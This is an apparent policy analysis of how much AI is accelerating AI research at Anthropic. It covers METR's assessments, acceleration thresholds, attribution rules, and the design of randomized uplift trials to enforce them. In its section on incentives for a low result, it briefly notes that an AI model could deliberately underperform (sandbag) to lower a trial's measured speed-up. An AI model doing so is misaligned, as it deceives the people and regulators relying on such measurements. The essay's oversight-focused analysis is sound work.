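By the summer, the difference between slightly less and slightly more than a doubling mattered in practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing risks from its models, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarizes the July version, to meet it Anthropic's models must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause.

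In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgment because models were scoring too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for those tests to show further improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less reassuring private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

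In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic and whether using the new model would do so. It tested the model over ten business days on five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of exercises in conceptual argument. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved it before it appeared in the model's system card. METR did not intend the work to verify whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its policies.

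Tests like these can show that a model is good at research tasks, but they can't show how fast a company is improving its models. That also depends on how much work staff give the model and what else limits their progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Opus 5.5 system card included an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.5.

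### What METR concluded about Anthropic in October

In its most thorough attempt to measure acceleration, METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 inside Anthropic, reviewing the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

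METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It described this estimate as highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa attributes the judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025, the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

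The interval reflects only some of the uncertainty. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, as its task-based tests did in the summer.

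The acceleration is also harder to see from outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in otherwise steady progress. That argument is much harder to maintain when Anthropic's recent unreleased models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80% of the extra speed (not of the year's total progress), and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports. That does not by itself show that AI was the cause, since Anthropic could also have hired better researchers or had a run of good ideas. METR also acknowledged that an unusually slow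 period before October 2025 would make the later pace look faster.

AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

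METR's agreement with Anthropic let it freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic decided which non-public details to remove. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Those details would have let outsiders begin to check how much of the extra labor had led to better models and how much had been stuck waiting for compute. METR acknowledges that without them, the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

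Bot Mutiny also reports that partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

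### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and estimates how much faster its researchers must have become.

A company can improve a model by using more training compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three, so the company has to discover them three times as fast. If better methods had previously contributed two-thirds of the progress, the company would have to discover them 2.5 times as fast to double the total.

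Cotra widens this to a factor of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI. With equal weights for labor and compute, the labor factor must be the square of this, or 4 to 9. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra therefore suggests a current labor factor of perhaps 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

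This is much larger than Kwa's factor of 3.5 for doubling the speed of research, mainly because Cotra is explaining a doubling of overall progress, which also depends on training compute. If the company has to find better methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast, Greenblatt's weights imply a labor factor of about 5 to 7.

A measured speed-up in researchers' work can translate into a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. With equal weights, researchers who work 1.8 times as fast find better methods 1.34 times as fast. If better methods account for half of progress and training compute for the other half, overall progress is 1.17 times as fast.

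Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a factor of about 12 from the company's internal models. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because self-reports have been badly wrong before and different assumptions would have given a very different estimate. If progress were proportional to labor, a factor of 2 to 3 would be enough. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, no amount of labor could make the company find methods 2.5 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, compute probably restricts research less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies.

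### A direct test

None of this evidence comes from studies that randomly assigned access to AI. It is not clear that any frontier company has published a randomized trial of its own research staff. Google's 2024 trial was of general software engineers.

A small trial could check a claim as large as Cotra's. If researchers' times on a set task varied as much as in the earlier example of 57 developers, a measured factor of 10 with ten researchers in each group would have an interval from about 6 to 16, which would exclude Kwa's 2.5. The group without AI would take a long time to finish. The company would also still have to estimate how much compute limits the benefit, because a trial that gave every participant plenty of chips would measure only the gain in labor.

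## Whether trials can supply the comparison an attribution rule needs

Several company policies and legislative proposals now deal with AI that speeds up AI research. Their rules are based on what a model can do, how fast a company's models improve, or how soon the company may use a new one. None restricts a model according to how much of its improvement came from AI.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration comes closest to an attribution rule, because the doubled pace must be "plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D", in Cotra's paraphrase of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Someone applying that condition must decide whether AI is a plausible cause, but does not have to estimate how much of the gain AI caused.

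Anthropic can also meet the threshold based on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 amendment to the company's prospectus, which says that Anthropic has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card assesses one existing model while the prospectus concerns later ones. A trial can test only existing models, so it could not have confirmed or refuted the November determination.

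The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measured acceleration against 2024. A model reached the "high" level for self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked that year, was like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This tests AI's total effect on researchers and does not divide a model's gain between AI and other causes.

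The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026, would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which a model could have even if nobody had used it to build another model. Reason expects disagreement over whether METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic would count as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. A mistake would be serious, because Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for organizations.

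Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a rule based on dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short and supposes that dangerous capabilities might be six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

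A waiting period is crude because it applies equally to a model that transforms research and one that barely helps. But an inspector can check it with a calendar and a log of which models the company's researchers used. Applying an attribution rule would require an estimate of how the company would have done without AI.

### Turning a faster pace into a share of the gain

Suppose a company's models improve by r points a year without AI assistance and by m × r points a year with it. Over t years:

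gain with AI = m × r × t

gain without AI = r × t

attributable share = (m × r × t − r × t) ÷ (m × r × t) = 1 − 1/m

This formula follows from the definition of the attributable share, but no published rule uses it. The calculations below illustrate it with other people's estimates or invented figures.

| Factor by which AI raises the pace (m) | Attributable share |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
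| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

The share of progress attributed to AI depends on the scale the regulator uses for capability. Suppose a model can complete one-hour tasks at the start of the year and four-hour tasks by the end, but would have reached only two-hour tasks without AI assistance. If the regulator counts doublings, AI caused one of the two, or 50%. If the regulator counts hours, AI caused two of the three hours gained, or 67%.

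METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough estimate. METR thought that the company's models were improving twice as fast as before, and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI's added help would be 1.2, so m is 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, and the attributable share is 40%. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI still caused 80% of the increase, the share would then be 18% or 53%.

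Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, since otherwise they would have to wait to test their ideas. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli calculates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. By the same arithmetic as before, the attributable share would be less than 25%. A rule with a 30% limit would therefore restrict Anthropic under METR's central estimate but not under Tadepalli's.

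Part of this disagreement is about what "without AI" means. Suppose AI multiplies a company's research labor by four, the company also quadruples its compute for experiments, and labor and compute have equal weights. Research becomes four times as fast. If the company would have bought the chips anyway, research without AI would have been twice as fast as before, and the share attributable to AI is 50%. If it bought them only because AI had made its researchers more productive, research without AI would not have sped up at all, and the share is 75%. A trial that randomizes researchers' access to AI cannot settle this, because the company has already bought the chips by the time the trial starts.

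### What METR's developers would imply

If progress is proportional to labor, m is the speed-up factor and the attributable share equals the fraction of time saved. METR's returning developers took 18% less time with AI in late 2025, so the share would be 18%. The table also gives the share if labor and compute have equal weights, and if, in addition, half of progress without AI comes from training compute.

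| Group | Proportional to labor | Equal weights | Equal weights, half from training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% (−9% to 38%) | 9% (−4% to 21%) | 5% (−2% to 12%) |
| New developers | 4% (−9% to 15%) | 2% (−4% to 8%) | 1% (−2% to 4%) |

A negative share means that progress would have been faster without AI. These developers were not doing machine learning research, so the figures are not evidence about a real frontier model. They show how a rule would work with data of this quality.

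Suppose the law limits the attributable share to 20%. If progress is proportional to labor, the returning developers' range runs from well below the limit to almost twice it. With equal weights, nearly the whole range is below 20%, and in the last column all of it is. The verdict changes from "cannot tell" to "complies" without any new data.

The new developers would pass in every column. However, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. The confidence intervals do not account for these omissions. A company that wanted to pass could use a trial with the same flaw.

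The assumptions about compute also determine how much faster researchers must become before a company exceeds the limit. An attributable share of 20% corresponds to a labor factor of 1.25 if progress is proportional to labor, 1.56 if labor and compute have equal weights, and 2.25 if, in addition to equal weights, training compute provides half of progress. For a share of 50%, the factors are 2, 4 and 9.

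### Without which AI?

Lorica thinks METR's findings sharpen the question of what regulators should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A rule would have to specify which tools the comparison group may use, because the measured speedup depends on them. Compared with using no language models, a company's research might be 1.2 times as fast with 2024 tools, 1.8 times as fast with its previous model and 2.4 times as fast with its current one.

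| Baseline | Pace with baseline tools | Pace with current model | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language models | 1.0 | 2.4 | 58% |
| Tools from 2024 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 50% |
| Previous model | 1.8 | 2.4 | 25% |

Comparing each model with the previous one, as METR's pilot with two models did, is easiest because researchers would not have to give up much. But if every new model makes research a third faster than the previous one did, the attributable share is always 25%, even when research is many times as fast as it would be without AI. The company could also lower the share by releasing its improvements in smaller steps. Two models that each made research 15.5% faster would together provide the same improvement as one that made it a third faster, but each would have an attributable share of only 13%.

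A baseline with no AI captures the accumulated effect of AI. But the baseline becomes harder to measure every year, as people forget how to work without AI or refuse to do so. The attributable share would also approach 100%, whatever the newest model contributed. At a company where AI makes research ten times as fast, every new model would have an attributable share of 90%, so a 50% limit would amount to a ban on using AI in research.

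Tools from a fixed date seem the best compromise. The company could keep an old model running for the comparison group, so the group would always have the same help. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the 16 expert interviews mentioned earlier, lists versioned snapshots and shared conventions for baselines among nine kinds of remedy for the problems of uplift trials. However, the old model might not work well with newer software, and people used to a better model might use it badly.

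The date would be somewhat arbitrary. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. If AI had made research in that period 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI, the share of recent progress attributable to all AI assistance would be about 45%, rather than the 40% calculated from METR's figures.

### Help that reaches both groups

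Suppose an AI agent rewrites a company's training software so that everyone's experiments finish sooner. Researchers in a trial's comparison group benefit too, even if they have no AI tools. If the shared software makes everyone 1.5 times as fast, and personal access to AI then doubles a researcher's speed, AI has tripled that researcher's speed overall. The trial measures only the doubling. If progress is proportional to labor, the trial's result would put the share attributable to AI at 50%, when the true share is 67%.

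Ideas spread in the same way. If AI discovers a better training method in March and the whole company adopts it, a trial in June will show no difference between the groups due to that method. Banning the comparison group from using the method would not help much, because that group would then be working on a model the company no longer trains.

A trial of researchers also misses the work AI does without them. In an extreme case, AI agents working alone produce half of a company's research progress, and researchers who get no benefit from AI produce the other half. Randomly taking away some researchers' tools would have no effect on their work, so the trial would put the share of progress attributable to AI at zero instead of 50%.

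Competition for chips can bias the result the other way. Suppose two groups of the same size share a fixed number of chips, and each group's progress depends entirely on how many chips it gets. The group with AI writes experiments faster, fills the queue and ends up with two-thirds of the chips. It makes twice as much progress as the other group, so AI appears to double progress in the trial. But the company has gained nothing, because one group's extra experiments displaced the other's.

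Comparing whole companies would avoid most of these problems, but there are too few companies, and they learn from each other. A single company could instead take AI away from everyone in randomly chosen fortnights. A year would provide only 26 fortnights to compare, and work from one would carry over into the next. A researcher who loses AI on Monday still has the code it wrote on Friday, and any effect on the finished model may take months to appear. A company that depends on AI would also have to stop most of its research for much of the year.

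### How a trial inside a company could work

No one has published a protocol for a trial that would enforce an attribution rule. The design below would address as many of the known problems as possible.

Someone other than the company would have to run the trial. Amodei proposes that AI companies take in outside evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could run a trial as long as the company could not choose them, dismiss them or edit their results. The regulator could pay them from a levy on all frontier companies.

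The operator would preregister the trial by publishing its plan in advance. The plan would specify the baseline tools, the tasks that count, how to measure time and quality, and when to exclude data. It should also specify how to convert a labor factor into a pace of progress. Otherwise each side could choose its preferred column of the table after seeing the results.

The operator would then draw researchers at random from the payroll and tasks from the company's own work plans, so that nobody could volunteer or hold tasks back. Some tasks would still go missing, and the operator should report how much they could change the result. Suppose the measured factor is 2, but tasks that would take 10% of the hours by hand are missing. If AI makes the missing tasks ten times as fast, the true factor is 2.17. If AI doesn't help with them, it is 1.82. Even a small amount of missing work can make a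 factor of 1.8 hard to distinguish from 2.

A rotating group would work with the baseline tools while everyone else kept their usual ones. With 400 researchers, 20 at a time could switch for two weeks, and everybody would have a turn within 40 weeks. The operator might ignore data from the first few days of each turn, while people readjusted. The company would lose 2.5% of its research labor if AI normally doubles researchers' speed, and 4.5% if it makes them ten times as fast.

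The company would also give each researcher a fixed allowance of chips, so that one group could not crowd out the other. Graders would judge the finished work without knowing which tools the researcher had used. They could also check whether the researcher had caught mistakes that the operator planted.

Under this design, the comparison group would still have software and ideas that came from AI. A researcher can go back to using the 2024 model, but nobody can recreate the code the company would have now if it had never used anything newer.

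The operator could publish the speed-up factor and its confidence interval without describing any of the tasks. That might avoid some of the secrecy around METR's assessment of Anthropic. However, competitors would still learn how much AI was helping the operator, which the operator might also want to keep secret.

### How many tasks it would take

METR's first trial is a starting point for estimating how large such a trial must be. It had 246 tasks and a standard error of about 0.079 on the logarithmic scale. A regulator who needs to tell a labor factor of 2.0 from one of 1.8 would have to detect a difference of log(2.0 ÷ 1.8), or 0.105, on the same scale.

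To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8. Here that is 0.038, a little less than half of METR's. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so:

tasks needed = 246 × (0.079 ÷ 0.0376)² ≈ 1,100

| Labor factors to tell apart | Approximate number of tasks |
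|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 25 |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 150 |
| 1.8 and 2.0 | 1,100 |
| 1.9 and 2.0 | 4,600 |

These figures hold only if every task is independent evidence, but tasks done by the same person are not, because some people gain more from AI than others. Suppose someone one standard deviation above the average gets 1.35 times the typical speed-up factor. If each person did ten tasks, telling a speed-up factor of 1.8 from one of 2.0 would take about 1,700 tasks, done by 170 people.

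The rotating design would require fewer tasks done with the baseline tools, because most researchers would keep their usual tools and supply plenty of tasks for comparison. If one task in 20 used the baseline tools, about 290 baseline tasks would be enough, compared with 550 in an evenly divided trial. Differences between people would again increase that number.

The amount of work a trial requires depends mostly on how long its tasks are. If 1,100 tasks were split evenly, and each took two hours with AI or four hours without it, the trial would require 3,300 hours of work, which is feasible for a frontier company. If they took two weeks or four weeks instead, it would require 3,300 weeks, or more than 60 years. Research tasks may also vary more than software fixes do, so a trial might need more of them.

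A trial this size would precisely measure AI's effect on labor, but the regulator needs to know its effect on progress. Suppose the trial found a labor factor of exactly 4. If the weight on labor is 0.45, research is 1.87 times as fast and the attributable share is 46%. If the weight is 0.55, research is 2.14 times as fast and the share is 53%. Nobody knows the weight that accurately, so a company near a 50% limit could dispute the result however many tasks the trial included.

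### When someone wants a low result

Participants in most uplift trials have little reason to care what the trial finds. Under an attribution rule, however, a high result could delay the company's next model, so researchers who own shares in their employer would have money at stake. Anthropic is now a listed company, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the new plan.

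Employees who wanted a low result could produce one without falsifying anything. A researcher who relaxed a little when working with AI, and took 10% longer, would reduce a measured speedup factor of 1.3 to 1.18. If progress is proportional to labor, that would move the result from above a 20% limit to below it. Working unusually hard with the baseline tools would have the same effect. Other employees might want a high result because they think the company should slow down, but there is no reason to expect the two groups' effects to cancel out.

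The rotating design would help, because the AI group would consist of ordinary work. If the operator took the times from routine records and chose the tasks afterwards, researchers would not know which tasks counted, and slowing down all year would be expensive for the company. People using the baseline tools, however, would know they were being timed. The operator could compare the hours they worked with their normal hours, but could not easily prove that they had tried harder than usual.

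The company could also lower the result by connecting the old model to its newest search and testing software, which would make the baseline group faster. An AI model could lower the result too, by deliberately doing worse research than it could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of this kind of deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging.

These incentives would depend on who had the burden of proof. A company would benefit from a small, noisy trial with a wide confidence interval if the regulator had to prove that it exceeded the limit, but it would have a reason to pay for a large trial if it had to prove that it complied. If progress is proportional to labor, neither side could prove its case with the returning developers' data. The new developers' data would let the company prove compliance, but a trial can be biased as well as imprecise, and shifting the burden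 of proof would not correct the bias.

### Whether a binding rule should depend on a trial

The best argument for using trials is that the alternatives also require someone to estimate what would have happened without AI, usually with worse evidence. Anthropic's policy already requires a judgment about whether AI plausibly caused a faster pace. METR's public assessment relies on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see, and a company's staff may badly misjudge how much AI helps them. A trial that an independent operator planned in advance would at least narrow the disagreement, because both sides could accept the measured effect on labor and argue about how much it speeds up research.

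Precision isn't always necessary for regulation either. Governments approve medicines using average effects that may not hold for a particular patient. A legislature could set the weights in the conversion formula, as it does for many other imperfect formulas, so companies would know in advance how the regulator would calculate their share.

Drug trials are a poor comparison because they test the product that the regulator is deciding about, whereas a trial of AI assistance would measure researchers' work and the regulator would be deciding about a model. Several steps between that work and the model would have no randomized evidence. Fixing the attribution rule's weights by law would make the result predictable, but not necessarily correct.

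There may also be too little time to run a trial. Paskov and colleagues found that experts worried about confusing how well people use AI now with how well they will use it in a few years. An attribution rule would have the same problem within months. If a trial took 40 weeks, the company would probably have replaced the model before the results came out. But a short trial at the end of a model's development could miss how much AI had helped at the beginning.

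A limit on the attributable share would also give a company over the limit an incentive to speed up progress from other sources. Suppose better methods and more training compute would each contribute one unit of progress a year without AI, and AI triples the contribution from methods. Total progress is four units, of which AI caused two, so the share is 50%. If the company doubles the contribution from training compute, total progress rises to five units. AI still caused two of them, so the share falls to 40%, which would satisfy a 45% limit even though the company's models are improving faster.

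A limit on the attributable amount, two units in both cases, would remove that loophole but would still require the same uncertain estimate. Tadepalli thinks the importance of compute favors regulations that restrict how much of it companies can use for research. A compute limit would have its own problems, but an inspector can count chips without knowing what would have happened had there been no AI.

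On the current evidence, a trial should not be the only basis for deciding whether a company may develop or release a model. The uncertainty about compute is too large, and a company would have too many ways to lower the result.

### Uses that need less precision

A trial could provide a rough upper bound on the share of progress attributable to AI. If doubling labor can at most double progress, AI cannot have sped up progress by more than the factor by which it multiplied labor. If that factor is actually 1.8, the share is at most 44%, however much compute matters. But the bound holds only if the trial measures all of AI's contribution to labor, so it could be badly wrong at a company where many agents work alone.

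Using a high result as a reason to investigate further would be safer. A regulator might start a review whenever a trial found a labor factor above 2, and evaluators would then examine the company's benchmarks, compute and unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic. A trial with about 150 tasks, which can distinguish a factor of 1.5 from 2.0, would be precise enough, because a false alarm would take up a few weeks of evaluators' time but wouldn't block a model.

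A low result should not exempt a company from review, because tasks withheld from the trial, AI-written software used by both groups, sandbagging, and researchers who want to avoid restrictions would all tend to lower the estimate. A large effect found despite these biases would be hard to dismiss if the operator had given each group its own chips and checked that people could work competently with the baseline tools.

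Trials would be most useful for checking what companies already say about themselves. METR (2026) gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and Kwa had to infer researchers' productivity from the amount of code they merged. Anthropic's staff reported a median factor of 4 in one survey and 2 in another. For short tasks, about 30 researchers each doing one randomized two-hour task could probably distinguish those figures. Checking the same claim for whole research projects would take longer, but it would need far fewer people than enforcing a limit that fell between 1.8 and 2.0.
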